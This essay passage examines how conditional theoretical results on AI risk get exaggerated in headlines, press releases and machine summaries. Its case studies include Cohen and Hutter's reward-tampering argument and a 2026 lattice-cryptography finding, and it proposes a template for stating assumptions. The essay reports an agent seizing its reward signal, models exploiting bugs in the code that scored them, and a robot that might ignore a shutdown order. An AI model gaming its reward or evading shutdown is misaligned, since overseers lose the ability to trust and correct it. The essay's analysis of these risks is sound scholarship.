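2. An advanced agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended (the box) over the one about the physical signal (the camera).
4. Testing one hypothesis against the other costs the agent little.
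5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

Four of the six contain "likely", "unlikely" or "probably", so even someone who accepts all six can conclude only that a catastrophe is likely, not that it will happen.

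A different design can also change the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote, describes ways to build agents with no incentive to tamper with their reward.

In one published version of the abstract, Cohen and colleagues introduce the argument with "Given a few assumptions". The condition is less visible in another version, where they mention only an idealized agent and say that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

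On Twitter, Cohen wrote that "under the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". This tells readers that the claim is conditional, but not what the conditions are. Near the top of an article for general readers, which The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They didn't mention the "handful of plausible assumptions" until several paragraphs later.

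Cohen spoke so strongly because he thought the assumptions were mostly true. Anyone who accepts "if A, then B" and believes A may assert B. He later put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 39 percent or more, given human-level AI by 2070, and said he had deliberately leaned towards optimism. He allowed only a 10 percent chance that the assumptions would fail often enough to keep everyone safe.

The gap between the conditional claim and the unconditional one depends on how many agents people build. Suppose each of the six assumptions has an even chance of holding for a given agent, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold for that agent is then 1 in 64. But if developers build 100 such agents, the chance that at least one meets all six conditions is 79 percent. The real figure would be lower because this calculation treats the agents as independent, and an assumption that fails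 for one design will probably fail for similar ones. Cohen's estimate may be too high, but he gave numbers that a critic could dispute one by one.

Some critics objected that an agent can understand how to get reward without wanting it, just as a monk can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. One also asked how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone.

Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, covered the paper in mid-September, about two weeks after its publication date. Its headline spread quickly, for instance through Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. The headline changed "likely" to "will", dropped the conditions, and replaced one particular kind of agent with "AI". The article itself quoted Cohen's tweet in full, including the condition, and noted that the paper calls nearly all its assumptions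 contestable or avoidable. But according to the excerpt on Slashdot, the article mistakenly introduced the subject with generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes pictures and another grades them, although the paper is about reinforcement learning.

The argument that followed was about Google. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that the company asked Motherboard to remove its name, because Hutter had done the work in his university post and the paper listed his DeepMind affiliation by mistake. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard's policy was to change headlines only to fix factual errors, and it left the original headline unchanged. Yet the full headline of the follow-up, published within days, summarised the paper as saying that AI "could end humanity", where the original had used "will".

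Other outlets had the same material and made different choices:

- Futurism's *We're Doomed* quoted the paper's conclusion together with the words "If these assumptions hold true", under a headline that ignored them.
- IFLScience put Cohen's phrase "not just possible but likely" in its headline without the condition.
- Das (2022), in *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, kept a "might" in the headline, but began the article by saying there was a high probability.
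- University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* was the most careful, and repeated "subject to" some number of assumptions three times.

The headlines also left out the most useful part of the argument. Cohen and Hutter asked other researchers to design agents that violate one of the assumptions, and lawmakers to consider banning agents that don't. For example, an agent that plans only for the next few minutes has little to gain from a long campaign to protect its camera. A reader who has read only that AI will eliminate humanity has no reason to look for such designs. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host introduced the argument much better in two sentences, describing it as one specific story about how things might go wrong, with clear assumptions.

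### Exaggeration in press releases

In the Cohen case, the university was more careful than the press, but evidence from health research suggests that this is not always so. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories about them. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice stronger than the article's, causal claims from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from studies of animals, cells or simulations. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article, whether or not the article was right.

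Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of press releases | Share of press releases exaggerated | Share of news exaggerated when the press release was | Share of news exaggerated when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
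| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| People from non-human studies | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| People from non-human studies | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The link between press releases and news was strong in both periods for causal claims and conclusions about people, but it disappeared for advice in the second study. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice caused this, because it includes even a harmless reminder not to eat too much chocolate. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found a broadly similar pattern in press releases from journals.

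These studies are correlational, so they don't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently. But other evidence indicates that reporters rely heavily on press releases, and the simplest explanation is that they copy the exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help draft and approve university press releases.

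Exaggeration didn't clearly bring more coverage in either British study. In 2011, for instance, 57 percent of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a Dutch study of 129 press releases, however, exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. It is therefore unclear whether exaggeration increases coverage, but there is no evidence here that careful press releases are bound to be ignored. Universities may also be able to exaggerate less, since Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that one kind of exaggeration became less common after the first study.

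### Generic statements and machine summaries

A claim can become broader without any obvious exaggeration. "Introverts and extraverts require different learning environments" is a generic statement, which describes a category without specifying whether it applies to some, most or all of its members.

DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles in 2019, according to the abstract reproduced in *Recently in the sister blog* (2020). They found that 89 percent described their results with generics, and 73 percent did not mention the participants' race. They also showed findings to 1,578 online workers and students, who judged the generic versions more important. Authors who want their work to matter therefore have a reason to leave out "some", and may do so without noticing.

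Language models can add further generic claims when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They recorded whether a summary changed a quantified claim into a generic one, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. Summaries by six of the ten models contained such broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did, but the Claude models' summaries did not.

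Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4o summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion. 65 of the summaries contained one, and the number rose to 80 when they told the model to avoid inaccuracies. They also compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

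By their strict standard, changing "the drug reduced deaths" to "the drug reduces deaths" counts as an overgeneralization, although the second version may be justified. Developers have since replaced all ten models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), examined how readers interpret such statements. It asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate 18 findings from psychology and medicine, each phrased as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale of how widely a generic finding applied, psychologists gave ratings 0.32 points lower than laypeople, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, each asked the same questions 50 times, gave ratings 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople.

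Scientists and scholars from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although these groups were small. So the caution probably comes from knowing the field rather than from general scientific training. A specialist who reads "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" fills in the missing conditions from memory and may not realise that other readers can't.

When asked how best to report a typical finding, 64 percent of human participants chose "this study suggests that", and only 6 percent chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52 percent of the time, often with the explanation that it was clearer for non-experts.

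### What carries over to theoretical work

Most of this evidence comes from health and psychology. Peters and Chin-Yee also used abstracts from general science journals, but none of the studies looked specifically at theorems or simulations about AI. The studies' percentages are therefore not estimates for AI safety papers, though some of the mechanisms probably operate there too.

The closest parallel is generalizing from animals to people. A laboratory mouse is a simplified stand-in for a patient, much as the robot in the off-switch game is for a real machine. In 2011, more than a third of press releases about animal studies contained conclusions about people that were not in the underlying articles. Most readers know that mice are not people, but fewer can tell that an "ideal Bayesian" who believes a chatbot is impartial differs from one who suspects it of flattery.

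Generics are at least as common in titles about AI as you would expect from the psychology results. "Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling", "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" and "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" all describe a whole category without giving a number. "Q shows that X" works the same way as the sentence about statins. Specialists in AI theory fill in the assumptions themselves, but a computer scientist from another field may read X about as broadly as a layperson does.

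Tense, by contrast, is little help in judging whether a summary of a theorem is too broad, because theorems are properly stated in the present tense. The summary becomes too broad when it drops the theorem's "if" clause. A study of machine summaries of theoretical papers would be fairly easy to run, and would have to count how often they drop that clause. The OECD's AI-generated entry on the flattery studies is one worrying example of an overly broad summary.

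Press releases probably matter less for AI theory than for medicine. Many AI papers reach the public as preprints, and the first people to describe them are their authors, newsletter writers and social media users. These descriptions serve the same purpose as press releases, but no press officer checks them. Reporters may rely on them even more than health reporters rely on universities, because checking a proof takes much longer than checking whether a study used mice.

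### Who gains from a stronger claim

Everyone who passes a result along has some reason to prefer the stronger version of it. Publications compete for readers, and universities compete for prestige. Sumner and colleagues mainly attribute exaggeration to this competition among universities and to the pressure on journalists to write more in less time. Researchers can raise money more easily when the danger they study looks large. Cohen published his estimate as an entry for a philanthropic fund's prize, where he described his paper as certified valid by professional computer scientists. He meant that it had passed peer review, and several readers objected that peer review does not certify that a paper is valid.

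None of this shows that he was insincere. A person who believes that humanity may be in danger has a good reason to speak plainly, and may think that a list of six assumptions will make people stop listening. Cohen and Hutter told general readers to "note how plausible each is". But readers who see only the conclusion cannot judge the assumptions, and they are the ones the author most wants to persuade.

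Companies that sell AI have the opposite interest. DeepMind asked for its name to be removed from a story about AI ending humanity and, according to Vice, declined to say whether it agreed with the paper. It may have wanted only to correct an affiliation, although Hutter's own website introduced him as a senior researcher at DeepMind. OpenAI had a commercial reason to deny that hallucinations are inevitable, but its denial was correct. An interest in the answer is therefore a reason to check a claim more carefully, not evidence that it is false, whether the claim is a safety researcher's warning or a company's reassurance.

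### "It is only a model"

It is also a mistake to dismiss every warning that comes from a model after seeing several inflated headlines. In The Straight Dope's *What are the chances artificial intelligence will destroy humanity?* (2023), a reader objected to the column's earlier dismissal of AI predictions as unfalsifiable. The reader argued that a critic who calls a prediction wildly speculative or completely wrong has to show this by addressing the evidence and the reasoning. The columnist replied that there was no evidence, only reasoning. That is often true of warnings about machines that don't yet exist, but critics still have to answer the reasoning.

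A useful objection to a model names an assumption and explains how the conclusion changes without it. Thorstad does this when he adds Dreamland to the power-seeking model, and Neth does it when he lets the human in the off-switch game make mistakes. Objecting that a model is simplified cannot separate good models from bad ones, because all models are simplified. Someone who rejects the power-seeking theorems for that reason has to reject the off-switch game as well.

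Even a successful objection of this kind defeats the argument without necessarily showing that its conclusion is false. Cohen meant his six assumptions to be sufficient for a catastrophe and never claimed they were necessary. If the third is false, agents may avoid this particular failure and still be dangerous for other reasons. Similarly, Mollick's objection to the viral claims about the chatbot paper doesn't affect the paper's finding that misplaced trust can mislead a careful reasoner.

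Cohen's paper is a reason not to dismiss formal models too quickly. Its central idea was that a system trained on rewards might pursue the reward signal instead of the task. In 2022 this was easy to dismiss as a thought experiment about a box and a camera, but by 2025 widely used AI models were exploiting bugs in the code that scored them. They did not take over any energy supplies, and their behaviour does not confirm the paper's six assumptions. Still, a developer who had taken the argument seriously as a possibility would have had a reason to protect the scoring code in advance.

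## Ways of stating assumptions that reduce misreading

Several fields have rules for how researchers state their assumptions. Most of these rules ensure that the assumptions appear somewhere in the paper, which helps specialists. But in the seven cases, the broadest claims mostly appeared in titles, abstracts, talks and headlines, and researchers cannot control headlines. Researchers have also seldom tested whether such rules change what readers believe.

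### Checklists and protocols

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required authors to complete its *Paper Checklist* since 2021. The first question is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, including "how much the results can be expected to generalize". The conference also expects theoretical papers to state every assumption behind each theorem, include complete proofs, and consider how the assumptions might fail in practice.

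NeurIPS tells reviewers of theoretical papers to judge whether the assumptions are appropriate as well as whether the proofs are correct. Answering "no" to a question on its checklist is typically not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS also says that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. This is sensible, because authors who expected punishment would have a reason to hide their weakest assumption.

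"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, the checklist's first year. Turner and his co-authors stated the assumptions of each theorem, but readers still misunderstood "most" and "power". The checklist has no question about ordinary words used in a technical sense, and it doesn't cover slides or press releases. However, one paper is weak evidence about a checklist, and stating the exact assumptions was useful because it allowed Thorstad to construct his Dreamland objection.

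Ecologists have a stricter format for describing simulations, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. Modellers who use it describe a model's purpose, entities, order of events, starting state and every rule, always in the same sequence and in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the model. For Schelling's checkerboard, that includes which counter moves first and how to treat counters at the edge of the board. For the chatbot model, it would include the rule that users voice each opinion in proportion to how strongly they believe it, which turned out to protect many of them from delusion.

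Since a 2020 revision, modellers who follow ODD also list the real-world patterns their model must reproduce to be good enough for its purpose. Someone modelling a superintelligence would have to leave that part blank, which would be useful for readers to see.

In 2020, when governments were relying on models of Covid-19, Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a broader manifesto in *Nature*. They told modellers to mind their assumptions, their hubris, their framing, the consequences of their numbers and the things they don't know. Their most concrete advice is to vary all the uncertain inputs together, because varying them one at a time can miss a change in the result.

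Testing each number separately can make a result look more robust than it is. In the game between two laboratories, a 10 percent risk of disaster and a loss of 10 for each laboratory produce a prisoner's dilemma. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma if only the risk rises to 20 percent, or if only the loss rises to 30, but it becomes a trust dilemma if both rise to those levels.

The manifesto is advice from experienced modellers, and ODD mainly makes models easier to understand and rebuild. Neither comes with good evidence that it leads the public to misread fewer results.

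### Words with fixed probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives some ordinary words numerical meanings in its reports. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

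In a study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the terms brought readers' interpretations closer to the official ones. A defined vocabulary therefore works better when the definitions appear in the sentence rather than in an appendix.

The IPCC's experience also shows that readers can overlook a projection's assumptions even when its wording is calibrated. Its long-range projections depend on scenarios for future emissions. Researchers and journalists often described the highest of these, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although modellers had designed it to explore a high-risk future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called that label misleading in *Nature* in 2020. The word "likely" in such a projection refers to the warming expected under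 the scenario and doesn't indicate how probable the scenario is.

A probability attached to a theorem about AI can only describe how likely the theorem's assumptions are to hold. Cohen accordingly gave a separate probability that his assumptions would fail.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued about conditional proofs for longer than AI researchers have. For most public-key encryption schemes, nobody can prove security outright. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same attack to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. They call this argument a reduction and the scheme "provably secure", but the full claim is that the scheme is secure if the problem is hard and attackers can do only what the model allows.

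Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised this language in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. One of their concerns was that the formal attacker may be weaker than a real one. For example, a proof might let the attacker read encrypted messages but not measure how long a computer takes to decrypt them, even though that time can reveal the key.

They also objected that many reductions are too loose to guarantee anything at practical sizes. Suppose a proof turns any attack on a scheme into a method for factoring that takes 2^40 (about a trillion) times as long as the attack. If factoring takes at least 2^80 steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2^40 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes or hours. The theorem is correct, and the scheme may be safe, but the proof isn't a good reason to think the scheme is safe.

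Proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption. About seven years later Victor Shoup found a gap in it, and other researchers soon repaired the proof for the case that mattered most in practice. Koblitz and Menezes preferred more modest terms than "proof", such as "reductionist security argument".

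Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied that their critique rested on misconceptions about the field. He and other defenders of rigorous proof think that cryptographers find out what a scheme is supposed to resist by writing exact definitions. A reduction also helps attackers and defenders see where to look, because a successful attack must either solve the hard problem or do something outside the model.

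Goldreich is right about the value of the proofs, and Koblitz and Menezes are right that the word "provable" misleads outsiders. Russell's "provably beneficial" has the same problem, because the theorem behind it also depends on what the model lets people do. Cryptographers have gone further than AI researchers in that many now calculate how much security a proof provides for keys of a given size, an approach called concrete security.

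### The lattice results of November 2026

The distinction between a theorem and its effect at practical sizes became news in November 2026. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, would break RSA and other common encryption, so NIST, the American standards agency, has adopted replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain problems about lattices being hard to solve. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Both replacements use lattices with extra algebraic structure so that they run faster.

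An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. (CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 cryptographers.) If k stays fixed, the running time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected.

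This result is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(16 log₂ n).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1024 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 steps | 2^2304 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 steps | 2^2704 steps |

The new attack is faster for every sufficiently large n but far slower at n = 256, the value that both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These standards reach higher security levels by raising k instead of n. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of k. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 (a 302-digit number) quantum operations.

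Before the papers appeared, rumours had built for two weeks, including false claims that RSA had been broken, according to Martin (2026) in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, reports that Elon Musk posted about hearing from a "few people" of an algorithm that could break RSA-2048, which protects much of the internet. Even after the papers appeared, Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) opened with "bombshell" revelations that Anthropic's AI had "cracked" the two new standards. It explained only further down that the algorithm beats existing methods just for keys much larger than anyone uses.

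CIRG published its assessment on 30 November, the same day as the papers. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, posted *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) that evening, American time. A day later, Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) discussed the standards by name and advised their users to do nothing for now. Within three days, NIST (2026) had assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

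The speed came mostly from preparation. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the American government on 16 November, which gave them two weeks. Anthropic had also been careful about wording in July, when the summary of its post on two earlier attacks, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), stated that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems".

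CIRG's statement was credible because it was specific. The panel named the standards it had assessed, explained which quantity has to grow for the attack to gain an advantage, and gave a figure for the computing resources the attack needs, which other cryptographers could check. It also wrote that researchers would probably improve the attack, and that nobody yet knew whether this would make it practical. Anthropic, whose result had caused the alarm, agreed that the attack posed no practical threat but said it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

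The preparation also fed the rumours. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that when the panel was announced, people took its existence as evidence of a catastrophe. According to Information Age, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticised Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the new standards. A reader who took the earlier reassurance to mean that AI had found nothing wrong with current encryption would have been mistaken. CIRG had assessed only the lattice findings, so it had nothing to correct.

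The companies and the government did not name the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes people panicking while the experts who could have explained the situation stayed quiet. There are good reasons not to help attackers, and this discovery may be more serious, so the two episodes are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that "no immediate threat" reassures people much less when they can't find out whether it applies to the systems they use.

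AI safety researchers could copy much of this. A panel with early access to the chatbot paper could have explained on the first day that the 50 percent figure applies only to users who never suspect flattery. But it could not have produced an equivalent of the 2^1000 estimate. The value of n in ML-KEM is published, while nobody has measured how often chatbots choose the most flattering evidence, or how likely a disaster is if a laboratory skimps on safety.

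### Do caveats survive, and do they work?

Many researchers and press officers fear that careful wording will reduce their coverage. Rachel Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2019. They assigned 312 health press releases from nine press offices to four groups. In the first group, they adjusted the headline and main claim to fit the evidence. In the second, they added an explicit statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. They made both changes in the third group and neither in the fourth. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

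Press offices did not always keep the changes, and some releases in the other groups used cautious wording anyway, so the groups were less distinct than intended. Adams and colleagues therefore analysed the results both by assigned group and by what each release actually contained.

| Outcome | By assigned group | By actual wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that fit the evidence, with and without an adjusted release | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
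| News stories with a caveat about causation, with and without one in the release | 15% and 10% | 20% and about 0% |
| Releases that got coverage, with and without adjusted claims | 55% and 55% | 58% and 60% |
| Releases that got coverage, with and without a caveat | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

Comparing the results by assigned group is the better test of cause and effect, and it shows only small improvements in the news. Comparing them by actual wording shows larger improvements, but this evidence is correlational, because press officers who keep a caveat may differ in other ways. Neither analysis gives much support to the fear that cautious wording makes reporters less likely to cover a study.

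In a series of experiments published the same year, Lewis Bott and colleagues had people read news stories with or without caveats, such as a statement that further research was needed. The caveats made readers more cautious about the findings without making the stories less interesting to them.

Caveats therefore seem to work when people see them, but about four in five news stories left them out even when the press release had one. Cautious main claims reached the news far more often than caveats did. An author who can get only one condition into the news would do better to put it in the main claim than in a separate caveat. These studies concerned health, where most readers have at least heard that correlation is not causation. Nobody appears to have tested a caveat such as "this assumes that the person never makes a mistake".

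### What machine-checked proof adds

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Someone who states a theorem in it has to write down every hypothesis. The central one in the off-switch game would look something like this:

for every value u, the human approves an action worth u exactly when u ≥ 0

Lean would reject the proof without this line or something equally strong. It would also have flagged a misprint that made a theorem false, and it forces authors to specify the order of their quantifiers. In Lean, nobody could confuse the two statements about checkers and programs that readers of the containment paper mixed up.

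A proof checker such as Lean can't verify that real people satisfy the assumption about approval, or determine which people, if any, "human" refers to. It also accepts theorems whose hypotheses contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. A proof that an AI is safe could therefore pass every check and still apply to no possible machine.

A formal theorem may also fail to match the informal one it translates. Martin reports that Lean confirmed the lattice proofs, but that according to Anthropic only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Even when the formal statement is correct, a verified proof need not establish the security implications that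 people attribute to it, as Knodel points out.

These questions will matter more as AI makes theorems easier to produce. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers on theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related subjects that one unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 2026. Not all of them have Lean versions, and OpenAI warns that some of the unformalized results "could have issues", which more checking can fix.

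A harder problem is that anyone with such a model could start from a conclusion and ask for assumptions that imply it. Pfleiderer called this theoretical cherry-picking, and it used to take a skilled economist some time. Now a company could commission a proof that its product is safe and an activist could commission a proof that it is deadly, and both proofs could be correct because they start from different assumptions. Reviewers, who once spent most of their time looking for errors, would have to spend it checking whether the assumptions hold for any real system.

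### A short template

When researchers describe a model's result to people outside their field, five pieces of information would prevent most of the misreadings in the seven cases:

1. The claim, with its quantifier. Does it hold for some cases, for all of them, or for most under a stated way of counting?
2. The assumptions that carry the result, meaning those that would change the conclusion if they were false. A long list of harmless simplifications only hides them.
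3. What happens when each of these assumptions is relaxed, with numbers if possible.
4. What the model does not show, especially the conclusion that readers are most likely to draw.
5. An observation that would test whether the model applies to the real case.

The table applies the template to an alarming newsletter headline and to a reassuring line from Russell's slides.

| | "MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional" | "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" |
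|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | In simulations, about half of the users who fully trusted a chatbot that always flattered them and could invent evidence became 99 percent sure of a falsehood. | For every belief the robot might have about an action, it expects to do at least as well by letting the human decide as by acting alone or switching off. |
| **Assumptions that carry it** | The user starts undecided, never suspects flattery, hears from nobody else, and voices each opinion as often as she believes it. | The human never errs, knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and can answer at no cost. The robot shares her goals and calculates them correctly. |
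| **When they are relaxed** | If she starts 77 percent sure of the truth, the rate falls below 3 percent. If she knows the bot may flatter her, it is at most about 1.5 percent. If she voices only her worry, 19 messages turn a 5 percent doubt into near certainty. | A confident robot stops asking if the human errs more than about 1.2 percent of the time, and a doubtful one at about 31 percent. With a sign error in its code, a robot may ignore an order to shut down. |
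| **Not shown** | How many real users spiral, or that anyone designed a chatbot to cause it. | That any existing AI has this kind of uncertainty, or that designers can give it sensible starting beliefs. |
| **Possible test** | Follow a random sample of consenting new users for a year, and record how often the chatbot flatters them and how sure they become of disputed claims. | Build a robot that tracks its uncertainty, let ordinary people supervise it, and count how often it acts without asking. |

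A newspaper could shorten the first column to two sentences: "In a computer simulation, about half of the undecided users who fully trusted a flattering chatbot became certain of something false after talking to it. Among users who knew it might flatter them, fewer than 2 in 100 did." The second column could become: "A robot that wants what its owner wants, but is unsure what that is, has good reason to let her switch it off if she never makes mistakes. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a confident robot may go ahead without asking."

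Headlines and slides have room for one condition at most, and the best one to keep is usually the condition most likely to be false for the people reading. "Trusting a flattering chatbot can mislead even careful reasoners" is about as long as the original headline, and "Theorem: robot benefits a human who never errs" would fit on Russell's slide. Neither states every condition, but readers can check the one it includes against their own situation.

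The template would not help with every case. For the power-seeking theorems, an author would also have to explain what "most" and "power" mean, which takes more than a line. Authors can also fill in the template badly, by relaxing only the assumptions they already know are harmless to relax.

### What caution costs

Hedging can make a statement less accurate. Turing's theorem is proved, so a writer who says that it "suggests" a limit on checkers wrongly casts doubt on the proof. The writer should say directly that the doubt is about whether the theorem matters for a particular system. If every sentence contains a "could" or a "might", readers can't tell a fragile result from a secure one, and they eventually ignore the hedges.

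Opponents can also exploit honest caveats. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades using the ordinary uncertainties of medical research to delay regulation. A safety researcher who lists what a model does not show likewise gives a reluctant company something to quote. Leaving the list out is still riskier, because a critic will eventually find the missing condition, and the researcher's next warning will then be less credible.

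The list also does less damage if people understand that precautions don't require proof. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1 percent. A possibility result can be a good reason to look into such a risk, but it can't establish how likely the loss is.

The cryptographers acted on this principle. CIRG found that the new attack fell far short of breaking the standards, but still recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that can switch quickly between schemes. In the Newsweek article *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) likewise argued that there was no immediate threat but that people should not dismiss the result.

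Precautions also carry risks, which need the same scrutiny as the danger. Ryan advised against rushing to replace keys or algorithms, because a mistake made in haste is more likely to expose private data than the new attack is.
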